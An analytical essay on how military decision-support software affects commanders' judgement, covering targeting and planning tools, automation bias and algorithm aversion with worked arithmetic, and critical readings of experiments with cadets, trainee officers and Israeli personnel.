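# How Algorithmic Decision Support Affects Military Commanders' Judgement and Coordination

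## How commanders decide and where the software enters

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers information, rankings or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. That person is usually a commander, the officer with legal authority over a force and responsibility for its decisions, or a member of the commander's staff. The staff are the officers and specialists who gather information, draft plans and coordinate units. Such software dates from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Early systems relied heavily on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program learns rules from examples. For example, a program trained on labelled pictures of missiles sorts new pictures by their resemblance to the old ones.

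Machine learning can make it harder for an officer to check a program's answer. A program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same result every time, and anyone can redo the calculation. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, points out that a machine-learning system may give different answers to the same or similar inputs, and that its user may be unable to find out why.

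### One decision, from report to order

Suppose a higher headquarters orders a division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more, to take a bridge within three days. The US Army teaches its staffs a seven-step procedure for turning such an order into a plan, called the military decision-making process. *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Army field manual, lists the steps: receive the mission, analyze it, develop courses of action, analyze them, compare them, approve one, and produce orders. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out the mission. For the bridge, the staff might consider crossing upstream at night with infantry in boats, or attacking at dawn with tanks behind an artillery barrage.

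The staff first receives drone video, intercepted radio traffic, patrol reports, and the division's own figures for fuel and ammunition. Intelligence officers work out what this information means. A column of trucks leaving the far bank might be a withdrawal or an ordinary supply run, and the plan depends on which. Planners draft options and test each one against an officer who argues the enemy's side, to find where it would fail. They compare the remaining options on criteria such as time, expected casualties and fuel. The commander picks one, alters one, or sends the planners back to work. Meanwhile, the staff issues warning orders, short notices that let the units start moving boats and fuel before the plan is ready.

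Then the units act. In Army doctrine, execution includes adjusting the plan to events, and assessment of how the operation is going is continuous, according to The Lightning Press' publisher's page, *ADP 5-0, The Operations Process (July 2019)*. Reports from the river therefore feed into the next decision. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described this cycle as observe, orient, decide and act, or the "OODA loop". Armed forces hope that software will help them get through the loop faster, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang report in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024).

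Real headquarters are less orderly than the diagram. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced an Army handbook meant to reverse the poor planning habits that observers kept seeing at training centres. Problems persist in the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a guide to planning for large-scale combat, where observers report that division staffs struggle to man their planning cells and to understand what each cell is for. Short-handed cells have the most to gain from a program that drafts options, but they also have the fewest people free to check its output.

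Not all commanders compare options. An experienced officer often recognises a situation as a familiar type, thinks of an action that suits it, imagines carrying it out, and goes ahead if it seems workable. Psychologists call this recognition-primed decision making. *The 7-Step Model*, a study of the Army's procedure, found merit in this approach and recommended that the Army adopt a planning model based on it alongside the existing procedure. The choice between them would depend on the officer's experience and familiarity with the situation. Software that produces a ranked list of options suits the staff procedure much better than it suits an officer who considers only one.

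Commanders also decide how much to leave to their units. Under mission command, superiors state the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. For example, a battalion crossing a river knows that the division needs the far bank by dawn, so if its boats sink, it can try the ford without asking. The US Army commits to this approach in doctrine that the bookseller Mondadori Store reprints on a product page.

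### Targeting, planning and supply

The targeting cycle runs from finding and identifying a target through approval and attack to assessment of the result. A planned strike may take months to complete the cycle, while air defence allows only seconds. Software can be used at every stage. Image-recognition models pick vehicles out of drone video. Other programs merge radar, satellite pictures and intercepted messages into one map, propose a weapon, or estimate the damage it would do. The US Maven Smart System grew out of an effort to sort drone video by machine, while Israel's Gospel and Lavender nominate buildings and people as possible targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting, so a program that only sorts intelligence can still do much to determine what is attacked.

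In planning, programs generate courses of action, simulate the enemy's reply and score the results. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental program that uses a language model to draft options. Speed is a large part of the appeal. Holland Michel cites a 2003 study in which a planning tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes, though that figure does not measure the quality of the plans. As of September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details about the use of such tools at the highest level, where they might simulate the course of a whole war. Most of the reported cases were closer to the fighting.

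Supply gets less attention. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists tasks that officials and companies had proposed for such software, including resupply, supply-chain monitoring and maintenance forecasts as well as artillery targeting. Wood and colleagues put logistics and maintenance in a separate category, process optimisation, because criticisms of one type of military software often don't apply to another. They are right about the criticisms, but a program that recommends which brigade gets fuel first still gives the commander a recommendation to accept or reject, and if the tanks have no fuel, the commander cannot choose an attack that needs them. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn of this kind of "cascading effect", in which systems with no direct link to the use of force affect decisions about whom to attack.

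### Description, prediction and recommendation

The output a program shows an officer matters at least as much as the department that uses it. Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish description, prediction and prescription, each of which leaves the human with a different job. The ICRC's examples range from a system that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle to one that reports with 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and that the best response is to strike it with long-range artillery.

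An officer can usually check whether a description is true, for example by sending another drone or asking the patrol. A prediction can't be checked this way before the officer has to decide, so the officer has to ask what it is based on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that follow from physical laws from predictions about people. Gunners can compute where a shell will land, but nobody has an accurate model of whether a garrison will stand and fight, or enough directly observed data to build one.

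A recommendation contains a further ingredient, which a little notation brings out. In the textbook version, a program recommends the course of action with the highest expected value:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{s}P(s\mid a,D)\,V(s)$$

Here *a* is a course of action, *s* is a possible outcome, *D* is the data, *P* is the probability of *s* if the commander chooses *a*, and *V* is the value somebody has assigned to *s*. A description concerns *D*, and a prediction supplies *P*. A recommendation also needs *V*, which is a person's judgement rather than a fact about the battlefield.

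In the bridge example, the program might give the dawn attack an 80 per cent chance of success and forecast 30 villagers killed, against 70 per cent and 2 villagers for the night crossing. If the bridge is worth 100 points and each civilian death subtracts *w* points, the dawn attack scores 80 − 30*w* and the night crossing 70 − 2*w*, so the dawn attack ranks higher only if *w* is below about 0.36. Two programs could use the same facts, produce the same forecasts and still recommend opposite plans if their values of *w* differ. An officer who sees only the ranking and disagrees with it cannot tell whether the disagreement is over the facts and forecasts or over *w*. Many real systems rank options by a score learned from examples instead of an explicit sum like this, and the developers' choice of examples then takes the place of *V*.

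The law of war does not specify *w* either. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. It sets a limit, so the top-ranked option may still be unlawful. The ICRC holds that humans must make this judgement. It also holds that officers are unlikely to meet their duty to assess all available information if they rely on one system's output alone, for instance to decide whether a building is a lawful target.

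Holland Michel describes systems that combine several analyses into a single recommendation, leaving the officer to decide only whether to rely on the system. Wood and colleagues observe that a program that sorts intelligence and one that nominates targets can make the same mistake just as badly, but they worry more about nomination because it lets people hand over to software the question of who might live or die.

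### The line between decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons uses a close variant of this definition. With a decision-support system, a person must act on the output before anyone fires. Both may use the same software, since a target-recognition model can draw a box on an analyst's screen or guide a missile.

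Wood and colleagues think the problems with weapons that take over only the last stretch of an attack are mostly unreliability and mistaken targets. Decision support also raises the question of how people use its output. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee any particular quality of human involvement. They are wary even of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps, which researchers have to find out.

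### What makes a decision good

Probasco and colleagues begin their paper with the story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle in the sixth century BCE whether he should attack the Persians. The oracle told him that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire, so the forecast was accurate but did not help him.

A commander can also decide soundly and lose. Probasco and colleagues explain this with a fair coin. Enough tosses will establish that heads comes up half the time, but they won't help predict the next toss. They argue that much of war is similar, because no quantity of data can determine in advance what an opponent will choose to do. A commander who chooses a plan with an 80 per cent chance of success over one with a 60 per cent chance has decided well but will still fail one time in five. A researcher would need about 80 operations under each plan to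 tell the two apart by results alone at the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance, 80 per cent power). No war provides that many comparable operations of one type, such as river crossings. Experiments and exercises avoid this problem because the organisers know what the officers could have known and can score their decisions on that basis.

Researchers measure accuracy, speed, awareness and coordination. None of these is as simple as it sounds, and accuracy is the easiest to misread. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles on a road are military, and a program flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles and 5 per cent of the civilian ones, it classifies about 95 per cent of all the vehicles correctly. But it flags 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so nearly three in four of its alarms are false. Studies therefore need to report missed targets and false alarms separately. A plan often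 has no right answer to compare it with, so experienced officers have to grade it, preferably without knowing whether a person or a program drafted it.

Speed, meaning the time from receiving information to giving an order or attacking, is easy to measure and to overrate. The ICRC notes that armies recognise that deliberately slowing down, or "tactical patience", can reduce civilian casualties.

Most researchers who study situational awareness start from the work of the psychologist Mica Endsley. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. At the bridge, an officer would see the trucks leave, understand that the garrison is pulling out, and expect the bridge to be empty by midnight. Attention and working memory limit how much of this anyone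 can do. Experimenters can test awareness by stopping a simulation, blanking the screens and asking officers where the units are, what they are doing and where they will be in ten minutes. This tests what the officers themselves know, which may be incomplete even when the map on the wall is complete. A program can also give a forecast to an officer who has perceived and understood very little, and who then has little to fall back on when the forecast fails.

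Coordination is how well the actions of separate units fit together in time and place. Researchers can measure it by counting late arrivals, duplicated tasks and requests for clarification, or by comparing headquarters' understanding of the battle with the battalion's. A tool may improve one of the four measures and worsen another, so researchers cannot infer its effect on coordination from its effect on speed.

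### Freeing judgement or hollowing it out

The central dispute is over how software affects the commander's judgement. Optimists expect it to take over the sorting and arithmetic and give officers more time to think about the enemy, the purpose of the operation and the law. The US Defense Department claimed in 2023 that data and AI let leaders "make better decisions faster", and the ICRC accepts that quicker and wider analysis could help commanders obey the law and spare civilians. Pessimists reply that a staff learns to understand a situation well enough to judge it by doing the sorting and arithmetic, and that without this work the commander only signs off on the result. Holland Michel expects the spread of complex systems to leave less room for human intervention. Gallitelli accepts the gains in tempo and the lighter mental load, but he warns against relying on numbers in war, citing Robert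 McNamara, the US defense secretary of the Vietnam years, among other cautionary examples. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, French and Lindsay (2022) look for a compromise in which software generates the options and humans make the decision. This works only if officers can properly judge options they did not help draft.

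## When commanders follow bad advice and reject good advice

Suppose a program examines drone video of the road to the bridge and labels a tractor an enemy tank, and a closer look at the video would reveal the error. An officer who orders a strike anyway shows automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or doing nothing because it raised no alert, when available evidence shows the machine is wrong. If the vehicle really is a tank and the officer dismisses the label because a machine produced it, the mistake is algorithm aversion. That term covers rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, and also rejecting advice that the officer would have accepted from a person.

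Striking the tractor is an error of commission, since the officer acts on wrong advice. Automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the program raised no alarm. For example, a program might fail to detect tanks parked under trees, and an analyst who relies on its labels might never search the treeline.

Both automation bias and algorithm aversion can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people when the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles failed. The units' practice was to default to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. Its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what the paper describes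 as the ship's correct identification of the aircraft.

Automation bias arises because checking takes effort, and that effort seems wasted when a program is nearly always right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, concluded that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An army that improves its software may therefore find the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

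Aversion to algorithms often begins when people see a program fail, and it can persist even if the program is normally reliable. People who are sure of their own ability also tend to reject a program's advice, whether or not their confidence is justified. Horowitz and Kahn, who draw on earlier research for both points, add that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, while time pressure makes automation bias more likely. War often combines high stakes with little time, so these general findings do not show whether commanders will more often follow bad advice or reject good advice.

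### Why less of one error need not mean more of the other

The arithmetic of a choice between two options shows that officers can follow bad advice less often without rejecting good advice more often, and vice versa. Trust and distrust are therefore not opposite ends of a single scale.

Suppose an officer identifies an aircraft as friendly or enemy, sees a program's answer, and then gives a final answer. Let *h* be the officer's accuracy before the advice and *a* the program's accuracy, and assume that the two make their mistakes independently. The officer can lose a right answer only by starting right and meeting wrong advice, which happens with probability *h*(1 − *a*). Call the share of those cases in which the officer switches *s*₁. The officer can gain a right answer only by starting wrong and meeting right advice, which happens with probability (1 − *h*)*a*. Call the share of switches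 there *s*₂. In all other cases the officer and the program agree, and the officer has no reason to change anything. So:

$$\text{final accuracy}=h-h(1-a)s_1+(1-h)a\,s_2$$

Automation bias raises *s*₁, and algorithm aversion lowers *s*₂.

Suppose an officer is right 77 per cent of the time and a program is right 90 per cent of the time. When the officer is right and the program is wrong, the officer switches to the program's answer in 8 per cent of cases, which lowers accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points (0.77 × 0.10 × 0.08). When the officer is wrong and the program is right, the officer switches in 30 per cent of cases, which raises accuracy by about 6.2 points (0.23 × 0.90 × 0.30). The officer's final accuracy is about 83 per cent, better than working alone but worse than the 90 per cent from always following the program. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research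 with the same pattern, in which people and AI together did worse than the more capable of the two alone.

Officers should not defer to the program in every case. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, an officer who always defers will also be right only 60 per cent of the time, well below the officer's accuracy without the program.

| What the officer does | Program right 90% of the time | Program right 60% of the time |
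|---|---|---|
| Ignores the program | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Switches to 8% of wrong and 30% of right advice | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Always defers | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Switches to right advice only | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The bottom row shows that an officer who could tell good advice from bad would benefit even from a poor program, though nobody achieves this. This ability differs from a general readiness to take advice. If an officer becomes readier to switch whether the advice is good or bad, so that *s*₁ and *s*₂ both rise by *d*, accuracy changes by *d*(*a* − *h*). This helps only when the program is more accurate than the officer. But an officer who learns to check the shape of the tail before answering can lower *s*₁ and raise *s*₂, which reduces both errors.

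Both errors can also increase together. An officer might accept wrong answers because they look tidy and reject right answers because they look odd. Kahn and colleagues hold that high automation bias necessarily means low algorithm aversion. That is true of someone who trusts all machine advice to the same degree, but not of someone whose trust depends on the wrong cues.

Researchers usually aim for calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the current conditions warrants. When the officer in the example disagrees with the program that is 90 per cent accurate, the program is right about 73 per cent of the time. For the program that is 60 per cent accurate, the figure is only about 31 per cent. The same program might be 90 per cent accurate on a clear day and 60 per cent accurate in smoke, so the officer has to know how well it performs in the current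 conditions.

The formula overstates how much the program helps because it assumes that the officer and the program make errors independently. Smoke that hides an aircraft's tail from the officer may also hide it from the camera. The officer and the program then tend to misidentify the same aircraft, so the program corrects the officer less often than the formula implies. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although firing on a friendly aircraft and letting an enemy one through have very different consequences.

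### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

In a 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz and Kahn reported an experiment very close to this two-way choice, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They first practised five times with feedback and no time limit. They then completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with some features partly or fully obscured.

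After the first answer in each round, participants received a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the teammate as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. One of the nine conditions had no recommendation.

People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. The finding about people with the most background warrants some caution, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

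They defended their use of the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

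In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to wrong algorithmic advice less often than civilians, in 3.9 per cent of trials compared with 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also report rates adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, which were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

These two pairs of figures seem to conflict because they have different denominators. The lower pair comes from 20 switches in 516 cadet trials and 143 switches in 1,592 civilian trials. Those totals appear to include trials in which the algorithm was right and so could not have misled anybody. The higher pair covers only the trials with wrong advice, which were about half of the total. Dividing 20 by half of 516 gives 7.8 per cent, and dividing 143 by half of 1,592 gives 18.0 per cent. The different denominators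 therefore explain most of the difference between the pairs, and the adjustment explains very little.

The higher figures better show what people do when the machine is wrong. Even these understate *s*₁, because some wrong advice matched the participant's own wrong first answer, so the participant could not switch to it.

### A doubtful measure of aversion

The same denominators cause a more serious problem for the results on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report aversion rates of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. If that were right, it would be the most important finding in the paper, because it would mean armies worry about the wrong error.

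These rates come from 229 of 516 trials for the cadets and 718 of 1,592 for the civilians. Each participant saw five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an algorithm, so there should be about 524 easier trials with algorithmic advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The totals therefore match all such trials, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. About half of that advice was right, so the 229 cases are nearly nine in ten of the cadets' trials with right advice.

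A share this high makes sense if it includes cases where the cadet and the algorithm already agreed. Cadets answered 77 per cent of the practice rounds correctly. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, correct advice usually confirmed what they already thought. A cadet who called a plane friendly, heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer would apparently count as averse. The 44 and 45 per cent figures are therefore unlikely to be rates of rejecting good advice, and they cannot be used as a value for *s*₂.

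Kahn and colleagues concede a milder point, that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The conclusion that West Point reduces automation bias without reducing aversion depends on the same measure. The arithmetic above shows that this conclusion could be true, but these counts don't establish it.

### What the cadets' lower error rate means

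The result on automation bias is better supported, though the design favoured people who tend to keep their own answers. Right and wrong recommendations were equally likely, so anyone who answered correctly more than half the time would do best to ignore the advice unless they could check it. The cadets switched less overall, at 6.5 per cent against 11.6 per cent for civilians on the paper's measure of average switching. Some of their apparent resistance to bad advice may therefore be a general reluctance to follow advice, good or bad.

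They also knew the task better than the civilians, who scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. But the gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

One result suggests that the cadets were selective as well as stubborn. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Civilians switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of cases respectively. The description was no guide to accuracy in the experiment, because well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. In a real headquarters, though, a test record may be the best evidence an officer has about a program, and officers are right to consider it. The cadets treated human and algorithmic advisers almost identically,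 which suggests that much of what the experiment measured was susceptibility to advice in general.

The study did not assign some cadets to training and others to none, although Defense One (2026) headlined its report *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. The cadets attended one selective American academy and 72 per cent were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar.

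Kahn and colleagues fairly reply that identifying an aircraft by its wings does not depend on the year, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects those three years. AI background did not predict automation bias after they adjusted for the group a person belonged to, which is a bigger problem for the training explanation. West Point may still teach something useful that the survey didn't measure, such as the habit of checking before acting, but selection could produce the same gap.

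The participants were also cadets rather than commanders. Their average age was under 23, they had volunteered for a 12-minute survey for very little course credit, and their answers affected no troops. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. Kahn and colleagues want the study repeated with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers. They also note that their design could not detect errors of omission, so the study does not show what cadets would have missed if the algorithm had given no advice.

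### From naming a target to shooting at it

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in Australia studied a task closer to deciding to kill someone than identifying an aircraft on a screen. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 filmed encounters of about 20 seconds in August and September 2024. They used a mouse to steer the crosshair of a simulated remote-controlled gun. In each clip, a stranger carrying either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone, approached a friendly soldier, and the trainee had to shoot or hold fire. The trainees' orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

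Some clips showed boxes and correct or incorrect labels, like those of image-recognition software, and others had no labels. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. In one set of clips, trainees did markedly worse when the stranger held a camera rather than a rifle, shooting people they should have spared. A correct label should have helped most in these cases, but there was no sign that it did.

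The trainees may have disregarded the labels altogether because the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people trust what they see over the output of a new and opaque system. Either way, people who hope such software will spare civilians and people who fear it will mislead soldiers both assume that soldiers pay attention to it.

With 81 participants, however, finding no effect is weak evidence that there is none. Even in the most precise of the four statistical models, the margin of error is wide enough that a correct label could have lowered a 50 per cent chance of the right decision to 40 per cent or raised it to 60 per cent.

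Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky had a much larger sample and a setting closer to a commander's work. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, they report two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from AI, because it seems objective, or to intelligence from human analysts.

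In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike threatened high collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, and he rightly complains that legal scholars have often assumed such bias without testing for it.

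Comparing approvals of human and machine intelligence is a good way to test whether officers discount advice because of its source, but it does not establish that their refusals were mistakes. If the system tends to be wrong about crowded buildings, extra caution there is good judgement. The comparison also cannot detect officers who approve too readily whatever the source. If both groups rubber-stamped their recommendations, their approval rates would not differ, and a researcher comparing only those rates would see no automation bias.

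This also helps explain how the Israeli and American results can both be right. Kahn and colleagues counted people who abandoned a correct answer after a machine contradicted them, while the Israeli team compared willingness to act on information from two sources. A person can trust machines less than colleagues and still sometimes defer to a machine's error. The stakes also differed, since participants in the aircraft task did not have to weigh civilian deaths.

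### Whether a simulated approval predicts a wartime one

The Israeli participants were military personnel using a faithful copy of a real interface, which is a great improvement on studies that ask students about robots. But their decisions in the experiment could not kill anyone, and an experiment cannot easily recreate a fourth night without sleep, a superior demanding more targets, or the recent death of a friend. People may also take more care when they know that researchers are watching.

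Vengefulness towards the adversary went with more approvals, according to a reader's summary of the paper's tables in the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post that reprints the abstract. If so, approval rates measured in a calm setting could be too low for units that have just taken casualties. The difference between human and machine sources might persist under these pressures even if the overall level of approval changed. It might equally shrink, because scepticism takes time and, in the research that Horowitz and Kahn review, time pressure favours automation bias. Disputed press reports that approvals in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds would fit that possibility.

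Officers can't discount advice for coming from a machine unless they know that it did. The NZ Herald, in an account of the Israeli army's targeting software, reported that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a human or a machine had derived the information. The experiment measured aversion among participants who were told the source. A general reading an unlabelled report has no reason to feel that aversion.

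Personnel in a real war might approve an algorithm's recommendations quickly because standing procedures require it, so fast approvals would not prove automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, bad results can follow even when the people following them have misjudged nothing. The fault then lies with whoever wrote the procedures. Training operators to be sceptical would do little good in a unit that punishes them for being slow.

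### What explanations change

The Israeli team also tested explanation features as a remedy. These show users some of the basis for an output, such as the source data or the factors that counted most. When participants received more detailed explanations, the gap between human and machine sources disappeared, according to Shereshevsky. Explanations also promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the algorithm's recommendations, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier on Security.

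Closing the gap would improve decisions if the officers had been rejecting good recommendations, but worsen them if the rejected recommendations were bad. Approval rates don't show which was the case.

The officer in the earlier example switches to 8 per cent of wrong advice and 30 per cent of right advice. If an explanation is merely persuasive and raises both rates by 20 percentage points, final accuracy rises from 0.83 to 0.85 with the program that is right 90 per cent of the time. With the program that is right 60 per cent of the time, accuracy falls from 0.79 to 0.75, which is worse than the officer would do with no program. If the explanation instead exposes errors, so that the officer switches to 4 per cent of wrong advice and 50 per cent of right advice, accuracy rises to 0.87 with the first program and 0.83 with the second. Both explanations make the officer more likely to accept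 advice overall, so they might look equally successful in a study that measured only acceptance.

An explanation probably helps an officer reject bad advice when it includes something the officer can check. For example, a system might nominate a man as a militant and list a phone number, a set of contacts and a visit to a known weapons store. An officer who knows that the phone changed hands last month can reject the nomination. An officer with no independent knowledge sees three reasons in favour and none against, and is likely to feel more confident whether or not the man is a militant. Even if all the listed evidence is accurate, the list can omit a fact that would have overturned the recommendation.

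Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that supports this distinction. The designs that did most to reduce automation bias encouraged users to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or took a lot of mental effort to follow could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. When time allows, a headquarters could have officers record their own judgement before seeing the program's, as the aircraft task does.

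A proper test of explanations would include recommendations the researchers know to be wrong, explain them as fluently as the right ones, and report *s*₁ and *s*₂ separately. Experimenters can do this with invented strikes because they decide the facts, whereas in war an army may never learn whether the man it killed was a militant.

### What senior officers say they trust

Most participants in these experiments ranked below brigade commanders. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw future generals and admirals. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people respond to invented profiles with many randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the responses. Each officer rated their trust in nine AI-enabled military technologies that differed in features such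 as purpose, precision, autonomy, regulation and the deaths they caused or prevented. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

The officers trusted the technology selectively. Average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise technology to 0.70 for the most precise. They trusted technology more when humans and machines shared control (0.68) than when it was fully autonomous (0.59) or manually operated. They also trusted systems for gathering intelligence more than systems for strikes. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it by nearly as much. Whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the technology made no clear difference.

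Civilian casualties affected trust most. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of casualties cut trust by 0.31, to an average of 0.47. This fits the Israeli participants' reluctance where collateral damage was high, but "trust" is ambiguous here. A system can identify targets perfectly and still be used in an attack that kills hundreds of civilians. An officer who gives it a low rating may doubt that it works, or may object to how someone used it. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers' responses to the civilian toll in his profiles seem to reflect something broader.

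Lushenko presents his results as evidence about strategic decisions, the kind that presidents and senior generals make about going to war. But he asked officers to imagine US Army forces adopting a new technology in a large war against a peer adversary, on the ground, in the air or in space. That is closer to buying and using equipment than to taking advice on whether to fight. He argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and invites others to test this. He also acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis.

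The larger problem is that stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. In the West Point study, cadets and civilians scored almost the same on an index of trust in AI, at 0.61 and 0.59, yet civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. The index did not predict individual errors either. Cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers, but the single score hid these differences. The gap between trust and behaviour may be even wider among senior officers. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that they can endorse the use of systems they do not trust.

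## What commanders notice, miss and forget how to do

An officer who rejects a bad recommendation usually knows something that contradicts it. That knowledge comes from situational awareness, which Endsley divides into three levels: perception, understanding and anticipation. Software can improve the first while weakening the other two.

Suppose the division preparing to take the bridge replaces a wall map, which sergeants update by hand, with a screen that plots every vehicle the drones find. The officers now see forty trucks instead of twelve. But the sergeant who plotted the twelve had read each report, noticed that the trucks arrived empty and left full, and worked out that the garrison was removing its ammunition. Nobody looking at forty symbols on a screen has a reason to work that out. An officer who does not understand why the trucks are moving will not expect the enemy's guns to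 run short of ammunition by Thursday. The software might forecast the shortage, but the officer would have little basis for judging whether to believe it.

### Seeing more without understanding more

Software can help a lot when it is hard to know where to look. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people searched for a hostile ship in a simulation. Those who picked the right ship also identified its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time. Showing participants a program's reasoning as well as its suggestion did not improve their accuracy. Other programs track users' eyes and steer their attention. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) reports that such an aid improved performance in simulated drone missions and made visual processing more efficient. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) cites a similar gain among people acting as commanders of a ground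 convoy.

A new display also gives commanders one more thing to watch. *Supporting dynamic change detection* gave some of its 51 participants a tool that helped them notice changes in a simulated naval air-defence task. Participants classified aircraft about equally well with or without the tool, but hostile aircraft hit the ship significantly more often when participants had it, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Participants with the tool also reported a heavier workload.

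Understanding can suffer when a program takes over the work that used to produce it. In an experiment on planning routes across planetary terrain, people with modest help adjusted their routes by hand to see how the cost changed. Their routes cost up to 35 per cent more than the best one. With fuller automation, the excess fell to a few per cent and people finished about a minute and a half sooner. But they stopped making these adjustments, were less aware of the situation and showed more automation bias. The adjustments had shown them what would happen if conditions changed, which an officer needs to know to anticipate events.

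*Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024) describes two experiments on planning truck routes to gather intelligence. In the first, people who used a decision aid relied more on rules of thumb, which led them to better routes. In the second, the aid improved their choices directly and reduced the workload they reported. However, someone who plans a better route with less effort may still struggle to revise it when a road closes, and route scores and workload ratings don't measure that ability.

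### Out of the loop

People who monitor a task instead of doing it tend to notice failures late and take over badly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. An officer who has plotted reports all night knows which ones were doubtful and what changed during the night, while one who has watched a program plot them may know only the current positions. If the program then fails, the officer who was watching has to reconstruct the night's events while deciding what to do next.

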